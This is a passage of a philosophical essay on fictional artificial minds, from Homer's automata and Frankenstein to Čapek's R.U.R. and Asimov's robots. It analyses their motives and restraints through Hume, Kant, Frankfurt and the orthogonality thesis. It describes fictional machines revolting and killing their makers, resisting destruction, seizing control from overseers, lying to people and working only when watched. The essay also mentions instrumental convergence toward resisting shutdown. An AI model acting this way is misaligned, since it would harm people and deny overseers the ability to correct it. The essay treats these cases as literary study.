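# How fiction portrays the motives and restraint of artificial minds, and what it assumes about values

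## Where a fictional machine's motives come from and what holds them back

Artificial minds in fiction are characters that somebody made, such as bronze guards, robots, ships' computers and synthetic people. An author who writes one has to decide what it wants and what keeps it from doing everything it wants. Philosophers have long argued about both questions in humans, mostly under the headings of motivation, self-control, free will and value. Their accounts give a way to compare stories that otherwise have little in common.

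The oldest surviving examples are Greek. In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BC, the goddess Thetis visits Hephaestus, the lame god of metalworking, and golden attendants in the shape of young women support him as he walks. In Richmond Lattimore's translation, reproduced in *Kourai* on the mythology site Theoi, they have intelligence, speech and strength, and the gods have taught them their skills. Homer gives them everything they would need for a life of their own but shows them only serving Hephaestus. Nobody in the scene threatens or pays them. Lattimore has them moving "in support of their master", while Samuel Butler's prose version of *The Iliad* has them busy "as the king bade them", which adds an order. Homer's lines are too brief to settle whether they help because Hephaestus tells them to or because they are inclined to.

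Hephaestus is also building wheeled tripods that will roll to the gods' assembly "of themselves" and yet "at his wish", in the translation on Perseus. Baines (2024) points out that the *Iliad* uses the same word, *automatos*, for King Menelaus when he acts of his own accord. But Menelaus has his own reason for going where he goes, while the tripods simply move without being pushed.

Unlike the attendants, who serve, the bronze giant Talos attacks. In the *Argonautica* of Apollonius of Rhodes (third century BC), Zeus has given him to Europa to guard Crete, and he runs round the island three times a day and throws rocks at ships. The ancient versions collected in Theoi's *Talos* disagree about his origin and his death. He is either Hephaestus's work or the last survivor of a bronze race. In Apollonius, the sorceress Medea bewitches him from a distance, so that he grazes the one weak spot on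 his ankle and bleeds to death. In a version recorded by Apollodorus, she promises to make him immortal and then pulls out the stud that closes his only vein.

That trick works only on a guard who wants to go on living. Talos might want to live for its own sake, or only because he can't protect anyone if he's dead, and the bribe would tempt him either way. According to the Washington Examiner's *Acts of Creation*, the historian Adrienne Mayor reads the story as one in which Medea first terrifies the automaton by making it aware of its own mortality, then offers the cure. Apollodorus's summary includes the promise and the stud, but doesn't say that Medea made Talos aware of his mortality.

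Some classicists think the comparison with robots is a mistake. Ahuvia Kahane, writing in *Artificial Intelligence in Greek and Roman Epic* (Domouzi and Bär, 2024), warns against projecting automata onto Homer. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* reports Sylvia Berryman's argument that these scenes show divine magic and nothing mechanical. The article accepts much of this for Homer's own time, but argues that Athenians of the fourth century BC had a working model of a robot in the slave. Its main evidence is Aristotle's *Politics*, which says that if tools could do their own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation", masters would have no need of slaves. Kahane and Berryman may well be right about the machinery, but the question of motive remains, because a golden servant needs some reason to serve whether magic or gears move her limbs. Aristotle's phrase contains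 the same ambiguity as the two translations, since a servant who waits for the command and one who anticipates it may want different things.

### Four questions

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes the classical machines as straightforward hopes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires. It traces the later stories of revolt to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* reports that many stories about AI are about control. That category is broad enough to include both machines that hate being restrained and machines that never needed restraint, and four narrower questions separate these cases.

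- Where do the machine's wants come from? A maker may have installed them, or the machine may have picked them up from its upbringing, from injuries, or from its own reasoning.
- What restrains it?
- Could it change its own wants, and would it care to?
- What would values have to be for the plot to make sense? They might be truths that any sufficiently clever mind would discover, or preferences that differ from one mind to the next, or habits, or merely the owner's instructions.

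In Apollonius's version of the myth, Talos gets his task from Zeus and shows no sign of reconsidering it. Little restrains him except a thin patch of skin, and whatever keeps strangers off Crete counts as good.

### A robot that does not steal

Some wants serve other wants. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake; an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Suppose a household robot has the final goal that its owner, who is behind with her rent, keeps her home. Money becomes an instrumental goal, and so might the gold watch on a neighbour's table. If the landlord forgives the debt, the watch stops mattering. (The claim that very different final goals tend to produce the same instrumental ones, such as staying in operation, is called *instrumental convergence*, and it matters most for machines that resist being switched off.)

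The robot does not take the watch. Here are four possible reasons:

- **Locked in.** A steel grille stands between the robot and the table.
- **Afraid.** The way is clear, but the factory scraps robots that steal, and a scrapped robot cannot help its owner.
- **Unable to will it.** The way is clear, nobody would ever find out, and the robot can see that the theft would pay the rent. It gets as far as the decision and cannot make it.
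- **No wish.** The robot cares about the neighbour as well as the owner, and taking his watch has no appeal.

The grille and the threat are *external constraints*, meaning barriers, threats or devices that stop an agent from doing what it wants. If someone opens the grille or the factory closes, the robot will steal the watch. The robot that cannot form the intention to steal and the robot that does not want to steal have *inherent restraint*, which comes from how the agent is made or what it cares about. This restraint still holds where no one is watching the robot.

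Restraint that comes only from a lack of desire can be fragile. A robot with no use for money has no reason of its own to steal a watch, but it might steal one to help if the robot's owner falls behind with the rent.

All four robots look alike from the landing outside. Kant saw the same difficulty in people. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he argues that no example can prove that someone kept a promise out of duty, since the motive may have been a hidden fear of disgrace. Novelists have an advantage over observers of real conduct because they can remove the fear, or the grille, and narrate what the character does next. Many robot plots do this.

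### Can reasoning supply a motive?

If Hume was right, the frightened robot could not become honest by reasoning alone. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reasoning by itself moves no one to act. He said that reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and without that want the total would not move him to do anything. Learning that one thing causes another also has no effect on what someone does if they care about neither. And if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one, because only an opposing impulse can hold back a desire.

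Hume also argued that beliefs can be false because they represent the world, whereas passions such as desires represent nothing, so they cannot be false and reason cannot contradict them. On his view, people can criticise a desire only when it rests on a false belief or when the person who has it chooses means that will not work. This led to his notorious claim that someone who would let the whole world perish to spare his own finger a scratch need not be making any error of reasoning.

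According to the *Humean view of motivation*, action needs a desire as well as reasoning. An agent can still be calm and decent on this view. Hume thought that what people call the victory of reason over passion is usually a calm desire, such as benevolence or the love of life, overcoming a more turbulent one. A machine character's level voice and unhurried manner are therefore not evidence that it wants nothing.

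On the *Kantian view*, reason alone can require moral action and move an agent to it. Kant agrees with Hume that much practical reasoning concerns only means. A physician and a poisoner, for example, need equally good instructions for their opposite purposes. Kant calls such instructions hypothetical imperatives because they bind only someone who has the purpose. The moral imperative is categorical, which means it binds people whatever they want. It requires them to act only on principles that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing.

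Commands of this kind make sense only for a will that might disobey. The word *ought* is out of place for what Kant called a "holy will", which does what reason shows to be good as a matter of course. A maker who gives a machine commandments therefore expects some part of the machine to resist them.

Aristotle had drawn a related distinction between self-controlled and temperate people in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Both refuse wrong pleasures, but only the self-controlled person has bad appetites to overcome. Aristotle ranks the temperate person higher, which is in tension with the common feeling, encouraged by Kant's examples of duty, that resisting temptation deserves more admiration. Aristotle also thought people develop good character through practice, becoming just by doing just things until they take pleasure in them. A robot that leaves the factory with perfect manners has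 skipped that process, so he would have had reason to ask whether its good conduct was virtue at all.

### Wanting to want

The robot that cannot bring itself to steal may have an inhibition circuit that blocks the decision, in which case the circuit seems to restrain it much as a grille would, or it may just have that kind of character. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied a way to tell the difference.

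In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt noted that people have *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. He used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it despite wanting not to act on the craving, while a willing addict takes it and is content with the craving. Frankfurt used "wanton" for a creature that has no preference about which of its desires moves it to act. He thought that having such a preference is what makes someone a person, so a wanton is not a person, however clever it is.

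His later essay *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) added *volitional necessity*, in which a person cares about something so deeply that he cannot form the will to act against it, and does not want to be able to. Martin Luther, in the famous story, declares that he can do no other, though he is physically able to act otherwise and does not lack willpower. Unlike an addict, who disowns the compulsion that overpowers him, Luther endorses his own inability.

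Frankfurt's test, applied to the robot, is whether it would remove the inhibition if it could. A robot that longs to be rid of the circuit is restrained against its will, but the restraint is much closer to being its own if it would guard the circuit against repair. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority to represent the agent. This objection is stronger when a manufacturer could have installed the approval along with the inhibition.

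Some fictional machines can control their own desires. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, discusses Catherynne Valente's novella *Silently and Very Fast*, in which the artificial mind Elefsis reports that wanting was the first thing it ever did. Elefsis wants to join the other minds it senses on a network. When its hosts deny it access, it does something few humans can do and moves the desire to a lower-priority part of itself. It then turns to understanding the family's child.

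### Caused and free

Everything a built mind wants comes from its design and circumstances. Hume is the classic defender of *compatibilism*, the view that an agent can act freely even if its actions are fully caused. According to Mattey's summary in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume held that motive, circumstance and disposition determine what each person wills. In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume describes the will itself as only the impression people are conscious of when they knowingly begin to move or think. In his later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he defined liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines, and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it.

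By that definition, the locked-in robot is unfree, while the honest robot is free even though its engineers caused its honesty. The frightened robot also counts as free, since it would take the watch if it chose to, but many later compatibilists treat serious threats as a loss of freedom. Opponents such as Peter van Inwagen reject the whole approach. He argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that if everything has prior causes of this kind, then human actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, neither of which is up to anyone. His argument applies equally to people and machines. One difference is that somebody may have chosen the machine's wants, and this difficulty becomes pressing with characters such as the android Ava, who leave their makers behind.

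### Does a cleverer mind have better goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom stated the *orthogonality thesis*: any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, with minor exceptions such as a goal too complicated for a very simple mind to represent. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at working out means to ends. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce.

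On Hume's view, reasoning only serves desires that come from elsewhere, so a machine that reasons better will serve its desires better, but there is no reason to expect those desires to be kinder. Hume counted benevolence, resentment and the love of life among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures", and nothing guarantees that a manufacturer will implant any of them in a machine. A machine's longing for revenge therefore needs as much explanation as a machine's love for children.

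A Kantian may object that the moral law holds for every rational being as such, so a mind that ignored it but otherwise reasoned perfectly would have a defect in its reason. How far the two sides disagree depends on what *intelligence* means. Bostrom's sense of the word is close to what Kant calls skill, which the poisoner has too, so a Kantian can accept the thesis about skill and deny it about reason in the full sense. Kant also thought that people often see their duty and fail to do it, so even on his view a machine might understand morality and still behave badly. Bostrom denied that his thesis depends on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them, or a very capable mind might never form them.

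Authors take sides on whether intelligence brings good values, often without saying so. A novel in which a computer becomes gentler because it has grown wiser assumes something like Kant's view that reason leads to morality. If the computer instead becomes more capable and pursues the same narrow goal with better tools, the story assumes only orthogonality, the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

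### The older pattern: Frankenstein

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) predates all the robots and supplied many of them with a motive. Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from dead bodies, brings it to life and runs away from it. He gives it no goal. Matthews points to its earliest memories, which are of confused sensations that it slowly learns to sort, and to its discovery of an abandoned fire, whose warmth delights it before it burns its hand. Its first wants are those of any animal. Then it secretly watches a poor family, learns language from them, gathers their firewood and hopes for their friendship, but they drive it out. Later it pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man shoots it. After that it kills Victor's young brother.

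In *Frankenstein*, the creature tells Victor, its maker, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Percy Shelley, Mary Shelley's husband, wrote in a review that the book's moral was that a person treated ill will become wicked. But ill treatment produces revenge only in something that can already resent. Hume described resentment as a passion that makes one desire another's punishment "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage" to oneself. The creature has that passion from the start, along with human organs, and the plot depends on it. The creature's defence is also open to doubt, because Victor warns Walton, the explorer who records the tale, that the creature is eloquent and persuasive, and it has killed a child who had done it no lasting harm.

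Very little restrains the creature from outside, since it is stronger and faster than any man. A bargain holds it back for a while. Victor agrees to make it a companion, and the creature promises that the pair will leave human society alone. When Victor tears the unfinished companion apart, the creature loses its one reason to keep the peace and murders his friend and then his bride. At the end it tells Walton that it was "the slave, not the master" of an impulse it detested. In Frankfurt's terms, it acted on its hatred despite a second-order desire to be rid of it.

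## R.U.R.: workers built without wants who revolt once they can feel

Frankenstein gave his creature human organs, and the capacity for human resentment came with them. The manufacturers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* hope to avoid that by leaving most of the human being out. Čapek, a Czech writer with a doctorate in philosophy, wrote the play in 1920. It opened in Prague in 1921 and in New York in 1922, and it introduced the word *robot*. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company on a remote island that sells artificial workers. The factory makes them from a synthetic living paste, which it kneads in troughs, and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. English-speaking audiences first saw the play in a stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), which cuts and alters the Czech in ways that affect the Robots' motives.

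### The cheapest worker

Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, how the Robots were invented. Old Rossum, a physiologist, wanted to make a complete human being to prove that God was unnecessary, and after ten years he had made something that lived for three days. Then young Rossum, an engineer, studied human anatomy to see what he could leave out. Domin says that people feel happy, play the piano and like going for walks, but that a worker who weaves or counts needs these things no more than a petrol engine needs tassels. He says the best worker is the cheapest one, meaning the one with the fewest needs, rather than the honest and hard-working one Helena supposes. Young Rossum therefore removed everything that did not contribute directly to work. The resulting Robots are highly intelligent but have no soul, and Domin's examples suggest that by a soul he means enjoyments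 and attachments.

In David Wyllie's translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Domin demonstrates that Robots do not cling to life. Marius, a Robot, would take the typist Sulla to the dissecting room, and Sulla would let them cut her open, though she knows that she would "cease to move". Domin explains that Robots cannot cling to life because they have no sense of pleasure. His colleague Hallemeier, who runs their training, thinks wages would be wasted on them because there is nothing they would like to buy. The company even lets missionaries and anarchists preach to the Robots, who remember every word but do nothing about it. Ten years later, Domin knows that a revolt has begun and carries a revolver in his pocket, but he tells Helena that bolts and screws would rebel sooner than Robots, only to keep her calm.

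Hume held that reasoning alone moves no one to act. On that view, a Robot can learn four languages without coming any closer to revolt, but a Robot with no desires at all would not type letters either. The Robots work so steadily that the factory has to blow a whistle to stop them, so something must be moving them. Perhaps orders drive them as fuel drives a motor, with no desire involved. Or perhaps young Rossum left in one desire, to get on with the work, and removed everything that competed with it. The second description fits Sulla better. Domin's only instruction to her is to talk to Helena, but she also warns Helena against a particular ship because the barometer is falling.

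A desire like that could involve as little feeling as Hume's calm desires, and the managers wrongly assume that a worker without feelings has no aims. Robots like Sulla could feel nothing and still pursue their work against people who got in their way.

The managers also overlook evidence that the Robots may have wants of their own. Now and then an ordinary Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", class it as a manufacturing flaw and send the Robot to the stamping mill to be ground up. Helena thinks it may be a sort of revolt, though nobody has yet given the Robots pain nerves. In Wyllie's translation, Domin also mentions that new Robots have something inside them that needs to grow, and that the company leaves a little room for "natural development". The 1923 version gives old Rossum's artificial matter "a raging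 thirst for life", a phrase missing from the same speech in Čapek's Czech text of *R.U.R.* The cramp has no explanation without that phrase, which gives the Robots a drive of their own from the test tube onward.

### Pain, irritability and Radius

Dr. Gall, the head of research, is developing pain nerves for the Robots "for industrial reasons". A Robot that feels nothing will put its hand into a machine, break a finger and carry on, so pain would save the company money. Helena asks whether it will make the Robots happier, and he says they will be less happy but technically better. An aversion to injury protects the company's property, so it looks like the safest want a manufacturer could install, but it also makes Robots fear the stamping mill, which did not frighten Sulla. Once Robots can suffer, the managers can use that fear to threaten them, which gives the Robots a reason to want the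 managers gone.

Gall makes the next change in secret. Helena, by now married to Domin, asks him to give the Robots souls. He answers that he can alter only the body, and he raises what he calls their irritability, which in physiology means how readily living tissue responds to a stimulus. Helena believes that Robots who were a little more human would understand people and could not hate them. When the secret comes out, Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man.

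Gall has given one of these altered Robots, Radius, an especially good brain, and Helena has put him in charge of the library. One morning he smashes the statues, refuses to work and tells Helena to send him to the stamping mill. He says that people are weaker and less skilful than Robots and only give orders, and that he wants no master. When she offers to have him put in charge of other Robots as their teacher, he answers that he wants to be master over people. But when Gall pricks him with a needle and describes what the mill will do to him, he trembles and his heart flutters. Helena has him spared, and he leads the revolt.

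Gall blames the revolt on his own alterations to the Robots. Busman, the commercial manager, calculates that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one in a million, which he considers too few to matter. He blames the sheer number of Robots, which he attributes to customers' demand. The altered Robots could have supplied the leaders, and the rest may have followed because they were used to obeying orders. Newspapers in the second act report that Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on a commander's orders. If ordinary Robots want only to carry out instructions, most of Radius's army is obeying new masters rather than rebelling.

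The Robots' manifesto supports this. It orders them to kill every human being, save the factories and mines, and then return to work, because "work must not be stopped". They spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they tell him that they have dug a billion tons of coal, are running nine million spindles day and night, and have no room left for the goods. They are still working even though the shareholders, for whom work was a means to an end, are all dead. Alquist asks whom it is all for. The Robots had thought it was for future generations, but before the attack Helena burned the only instructions for making Robots, and nobody can reconstruct them.

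### Does suffering lead to a wish to rule?

A creature that feels pain has a reason to avoid what hurts it, but it will resent the person who hurts it only if it is also capable of resentment, which Hume counted as a separate instinct. Wanting to govern that person requires a further motive. That motive might be safety, since Robots who controlled the managers could not be sent to the mill. Mastery would then be an instrumental goal. The Robots would have good reason to fear the managers. Before he learns how far the revolt has spread, Domin plans to build a factory in every country, so that Robots from different factories will speak different languages and hate one another.

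Radius doesn't argue like this, though. A Robot mainly concerned with its safety would have taken the teaching post. The manifesto, as Domin reads it aloud, calls humans parasites and Robots stronger and more intelligent, and it contains no complaint of cruelty. Helena assumes the Robots' grievance is suffering, but Radius expresses contempt and ambition, and pain nerves don't account for either.

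The Robots seem to have copied the wish to rule from humans. Their leader, Radius, has had free use of a library. When American workers smashed Robots, people gave the Robots guns to use against the workers, and governments then turned Robots into soldiers. When Alquist asks why they destroyed mankind, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human has to slaughter and dominate, and tells him to "Read history."

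In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) finds a deeper source for Radius's wish to rule humans in the German philosopher Hegel, whose work Čapek knew. In Hegel's account of master and slave, a mind becomes fully aware of itself by risking its life to make another mind recognise it. Czech speakers can leave out the word for "I", and Kinyon points out that Radius first uses it in this conversation, when he says he wants to be lord of humans. His victory defeats its purpose, because the dead cannot recognise anyone as their lord. This account explains why authority over Robots was not enough for him, but it assumes that every self-aware being craves recognition, which is close to what needs proving. The books Radius has read would explain the same ambition with fewer assumptions. Kinyon also calls him fearless, which is hard to reconcile with Gall's examination, though Hegel's argument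 would apply equally to someone who risked death while terrified.

Selver cut a second Robot leader, Damon, and gave some of his lines to Radius. According to Kinyon, Damon orders Alquist to experiment on living Robots for the good of all and is cut open himself. She reads him as a test of Kant, because he acts from duty alone until he faces his own death and then discovers that he wants to live. On a Humean reading, he had wanted to live all along, but nothing had yet revealed it.

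### Two Robots in the laboratory

Gall also built a Robot to resemble Helena and gave her the same name. He considers her a failure, lovely but useless for work, and says she goes about as if in a dream. In the last scene, she watches the sun rise with a male Robot, Primus, in Alquist's laboratory. She tells him about some puppies in an abandoned garden and asks, "What am I for?", a question no one in the first act would have needed to ask about a Robot.

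Alquist wakes to the sound of laughter and repeats Domin's old demonstration by telling Primus to take the second Helena to the dissecting room. Marius would have obeyed, but Primus threatens to kill Alquist, then offers himself in her place, and she tries to go in place of Primus. Sulla would have walked into that room because her life meant nothing to her, while this Helena would do so because Primus means more to her than her life. An observer who saw only the walk could not tell the two apart. Alquist lets the pair go and calls them Adam and Eve.

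Čapek pairs love with revolt, which is plausible up to a point because the attachment that makes Primus ready to die also makes him ready to kill. But a capacity to feel does not determine what a mind will care about. Gall made both Radius, who is full of hatred, and the second Helena, who is fond of puppies.

The order of events is also less clear in the fuller text. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes a line absent from the 1923 version, in which a Robot tells Alquist that they were machines but that horror and suffering have turned them into beings with souls. Kinyon reads this scene as a response to the deaths of the humans. If she is right, the Robots developed a conscience only after the massacre, too late for it to restrain them. Alquist's last speech is also longer in the Czech. The 1923 text stops at Adam and Eve, but Kinyon reports that the Czech Alquist goes on to proclaim that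 man will again be lord of the universe. Čapek was unsure what his ending implied.

### Slaves or machines?

The play's vocabulary supports reading it as a story about labour. Seton Hill University's introduction, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, translates the Czech *robota* as drudgery or servitude and credits Čapek's brother Josef with coining "robot". Domin buys and sells Robots and dreams of a human aristocracy living on the work of "millions of mechanical slaves". Helena arrives on behalf of a league that wants to free them and pay them wages. On this reading, the managers' claim that Robots feel nothing is what owners would like to believe, and "Robot's Cramp" is a refusal to work that the managers treat as a defect.

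Čapek did not necessarily side with the rebels. Kinyon likens Radius to the communist leaders Čapek portrayed elsewhere, who speak for the group while seeking power for themselves. The comparison with slavery is also limited because enslaved people had lives and wants of their own before anyone owned them. Their wish for freedom needs no special explanation, whereas Čapek has to show how a Robot could come to want anything.

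The play can be read as a warning about machines partly because Čapek wrote it soon after the First World War. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, describes his horror at the war's mechanical and chemical weapons and quotes him telling the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". In the play, people lose control of their invention before any Robot disobeys. They have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more soldiers and manufacturers keep ordering. Gall says nobody has had the courage to demand a halt. Humanity would die out even if every Robot stayed as docile as Sulla, so the warning doesn't depend on what Robots want.

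Čapek's own comments lean towards that side of the play, though he disliked the attention critics gave to the Robots. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots". Ars Technica's *A “robot” should be chemical, not steel* (2024) describes a 1935 newspaper column in which he also objected that the word had come to mean a mechanical device, when he had imagined humanlike beings made by chemistry. The difference affects the plot. Čapek's rebels have nerves, which someone gave them for a stated reason, so writers who kept the revolt but made their robots of metal had to explain the anger in another way. Isaac Asimov also made his robots of metal, but he dropped the revolt.

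## Asimov's robots: restraint built into the mind

Isaac Asimov, an American writer and biochemist, published his first robot story in 1940. He recalled in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that science fiction by then had a stock plot in which people created robots and the robots destroyed them. He decided that his robots would not "turn stupidly" on their makers just to repeat the punishment of Faust. He called the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex." In his stories, this fear has led to strict laws against robots on Earth, so the manufacturer, United States Robots, tests and sells most of its products in space and has to keep persuading the public that they are safe.

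The company builds the safeguards into each robot's brain. Asimov credited these Three Laws of Robotics to his editor, John W. Campbell, who replied that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. All three first appear together in a story about two engineers on Mercury by Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
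2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's Laws give robots motives as well as limits. A physical barrier would be enough to stop a robot from injuring people, but the second half of the First Law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. To obey it, a robot has to look out for danger and act to prevent it.

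### The robot that runs in circles

The engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the Sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is circling the pool, staggering and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell explains that the Laws work through "potentials" in the robot's brain, each pushing with a strength that depends on the circumstances. Under a legal code, Speedy would have to fetch the selenium whatever the risk, because an order outranks self-protection. But Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law and gave him an unusual "allergy to danger". Donovan also gave the order casually, so the Second Law potential was weak. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes a robot's iron body. As Speedy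 approaches, the danger grows and the Third Law potential rises, until at a certain distance the two potentials cancel out.

Asimov gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 6/(1 + *r*), where *r* is his distance from the pool in miles.

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
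|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 2 | 1 | approaches |
| 2 miles | 2 | 2 | gets no closer |
| 1 mile | 2 | 3 | retreats |

More generally, if the order has strength *P* and the danger at the pool has strength *k*, the robot gets stuck at distance *r* = *k*/*P* − 1. An urgent order with a strength of 7 would take Speedy all the way in, because the danger never exceeds 6. The casual order would also take him in if the danger at the pool had an ordinary strength of 1.5. He gets stuck because the company made him more sensitive to danger and Donovan gave the order casually.

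The same arithmetic explains why the engineers' first rescue fails. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, to drive Speedy from the pool back to them. The gas doubles the danger to 12/(1 + *r*), which moves the sticking point out to five miles. When the gas drifts off, the sticking point moves back to two miles, and Speedy returns there.

The balance between the laws explains how far Speedy stays from the pool but not why he runs around it, since he could stand still at that distance. Powell guesses that the balance has put half the pathways in Speedy's brain out of order, much as drink does in a human. *Robots, Slaves in Isaac Asimov's Robot Stories* describes the basic command structure of any machine as "Do!/Done!", with no reasonable hesitation in between, but Speedy does hesitate. The paper also treats Asimov's robots as social beings.

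Powell walks out into sunlight that will kill him within minutes. Because he is in danger, an old robot that normally cannot move without a rider comes after him and ignores his order to stay away. Then Speedy snaps out of his trance and carries Powell to the shade. Powell had not been certain this would work on a robot in Speedy's state. He cures Speedy by supplying a stronger impulse, without ever trying to reason with him about which Law ranks higher. This fits Hume's view that only an opposing impulse can hold back a desire.

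### Good service from false beliefs

In "Reason", one of the nine stories in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the same engineers assemble a robot called Cutie on a space station that beams solar energy to the planets. Cutie refuses to believe they made him. He reasons that he exists because he thinks, and that no being can create another superior to itself. He argues that humans are soft, need food and fall unconscious every night, so something else must have made him. Everyone on the station serves the Energy Converter, so he concludes that it is the Master.

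Cutie converts the other robots and bars the two men from the control room. When the men build another robot in front of him, he says they only put together parts the Master had made. He thinks the Master supplied the library's books to comfort weaker minds. Then an electron storm arrives that could knock the beam off course, and the stray beam would burn hundreds of square miles of the Earth. Cutie, who does not believe the Earth exists, holds the beam steadier than any human could, and says he was keeping the dials where the Master wants them.

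Powell decides that Cutie was following the First Law "whether he knows it or not", and that he disobeyed orders because he could run the station more safely than the men could. This is hard to accept, because a robot cannot act to protect people he thinks are imaginary unless he knows at some level that they are real. In Asimov's later novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective argues that a robot can keep or break the First Law only as far as its knowledge goes. A murderer could have one robot poison a drink and another serve it, without either knowing that it was helping to kill someone. Powell's explanation fits "Reason" poorly because Asimov first published the story in 1941, before he had stated all three Laws, and added the references to them for the book.

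More plausibly, Cutie's designers gave him a desire to keep the dials level, and he made up a religion to go with it. Powell asks what difference Cutie's beliefs make. They make none as long as level dials keep the Earth safe. But if a dial were faulty, Cutie would burn a city without guilt, and no telescope or book would change his mind.

### What counts as harm

The First Law doesn't define harm. In "Liar!", a manufacturing accident produces Herbie, a robot who can read minds. He finds science textbooks dull but loves romantic novels, because they help him understand what he sees in people's heads. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. He tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. He also assures Bogert that Bogert is the better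 mathematician of the two of them, although Herbie can solve the director's equations in a quarter of the time.

None of this is true. Herbie can read minds, so a disappointment is as plain to him as a broken arm. He treats hurt feelings as injuries and lies to prevent them, but he considers only the next few minutes. Calvin begins to wear make-up and talk as if she were happy, and she suffers much more when she learns that the man is going to marry someone else.

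Susan Calvin takes revenge on Herbie by repeating a dilemma until his mind collapses. Her colleagues want to know what went wrong in his manufacture, and she tells him that he must answer because silence will hurt them, but that he can't answer because it will hurt them to have a machine solve what they could not. Because Herbie cannot set aside his restraint, anyone who understands it can use it to destroy him. Asimov's later robots are tougher. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), advanced models compare the amounts of harm and choose the smaller, or pick at random when the two are equal. Other writers took Herbie's broad idea of harm further, notably Jack Williamson, whose humanoids protect people from practically everything.

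### Half of the First Law

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) concerns robots with a weakened First Law. Researchers at a space base work for short periods in mild gamma radiation, which does them little harm but ruins positronic brains. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue the researchers and destroying themselves, so the company supplies a few robots that may not harm a human but have no duty to prevent harm.

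Calvin explains why this is dangerous. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over someone's head, which wouldn't count as harm as long as the robot knew it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it. Each step is permitted, even though the two together would kill the person. The robot would still need some reason to want the person dead, because removing a restraint doesn't supply a motive.

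Calvin thinks robots already have a motive to rebel, because any normal mind resents domination, especially by inferiors, and robots know they are stronger and often cleverer than the people who give them orders. She believes only the First Law keeps them servile. The plot partly supports her view. An irritated physicist tells one of the modified robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among 62 ordinary robots that look identical. It lies about what it is, outwits several tests and takes pride in doing so. When Calvin catches it, it tries to attack her. But it might also be attacking because it desperately wants to obey the order to stay lost.

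### A robot or a very good man

In most of Asimov's robot stories, the characters must work out a robot's motive from its conduct, which is often misleading. In "Catch That Rabbit" (1944), a mining robot works perfectly while the engineers are watching and produces nothing when they leave. The robot is overloaded, though a human who behaved this way would be shirking. In emergencies it must direct six smaller robots at once, and having a human present reduces the initiative it needs.

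In "Evidence" (1946), Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, and his opponent claims that he is a robot because nobody has seen him eat or sleep. Calvin points out that Byerley's behaviour could prove he is human, if he broke one of the Laws, but could never prove he is a robot. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot or "a very good man", because decent people also avoid injuring others, defer to proper authority and look after themselves. During a speech a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does, which convinces the voters that he is human. Calvin later remarks that a robot could have hit the heckler if the heckler was a robot too.

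Kant said that no example can prove that someone acted from duty. Calvin's point is narrower. She assumes that robots reliably keep the Laws and asks only whether a robot or a person is keeping them. She doesn't much mind which it is. When someone asks her whether robots are so different from people, she says they are worlds apart, because "Robots are essentially decent."

### From people to humanity

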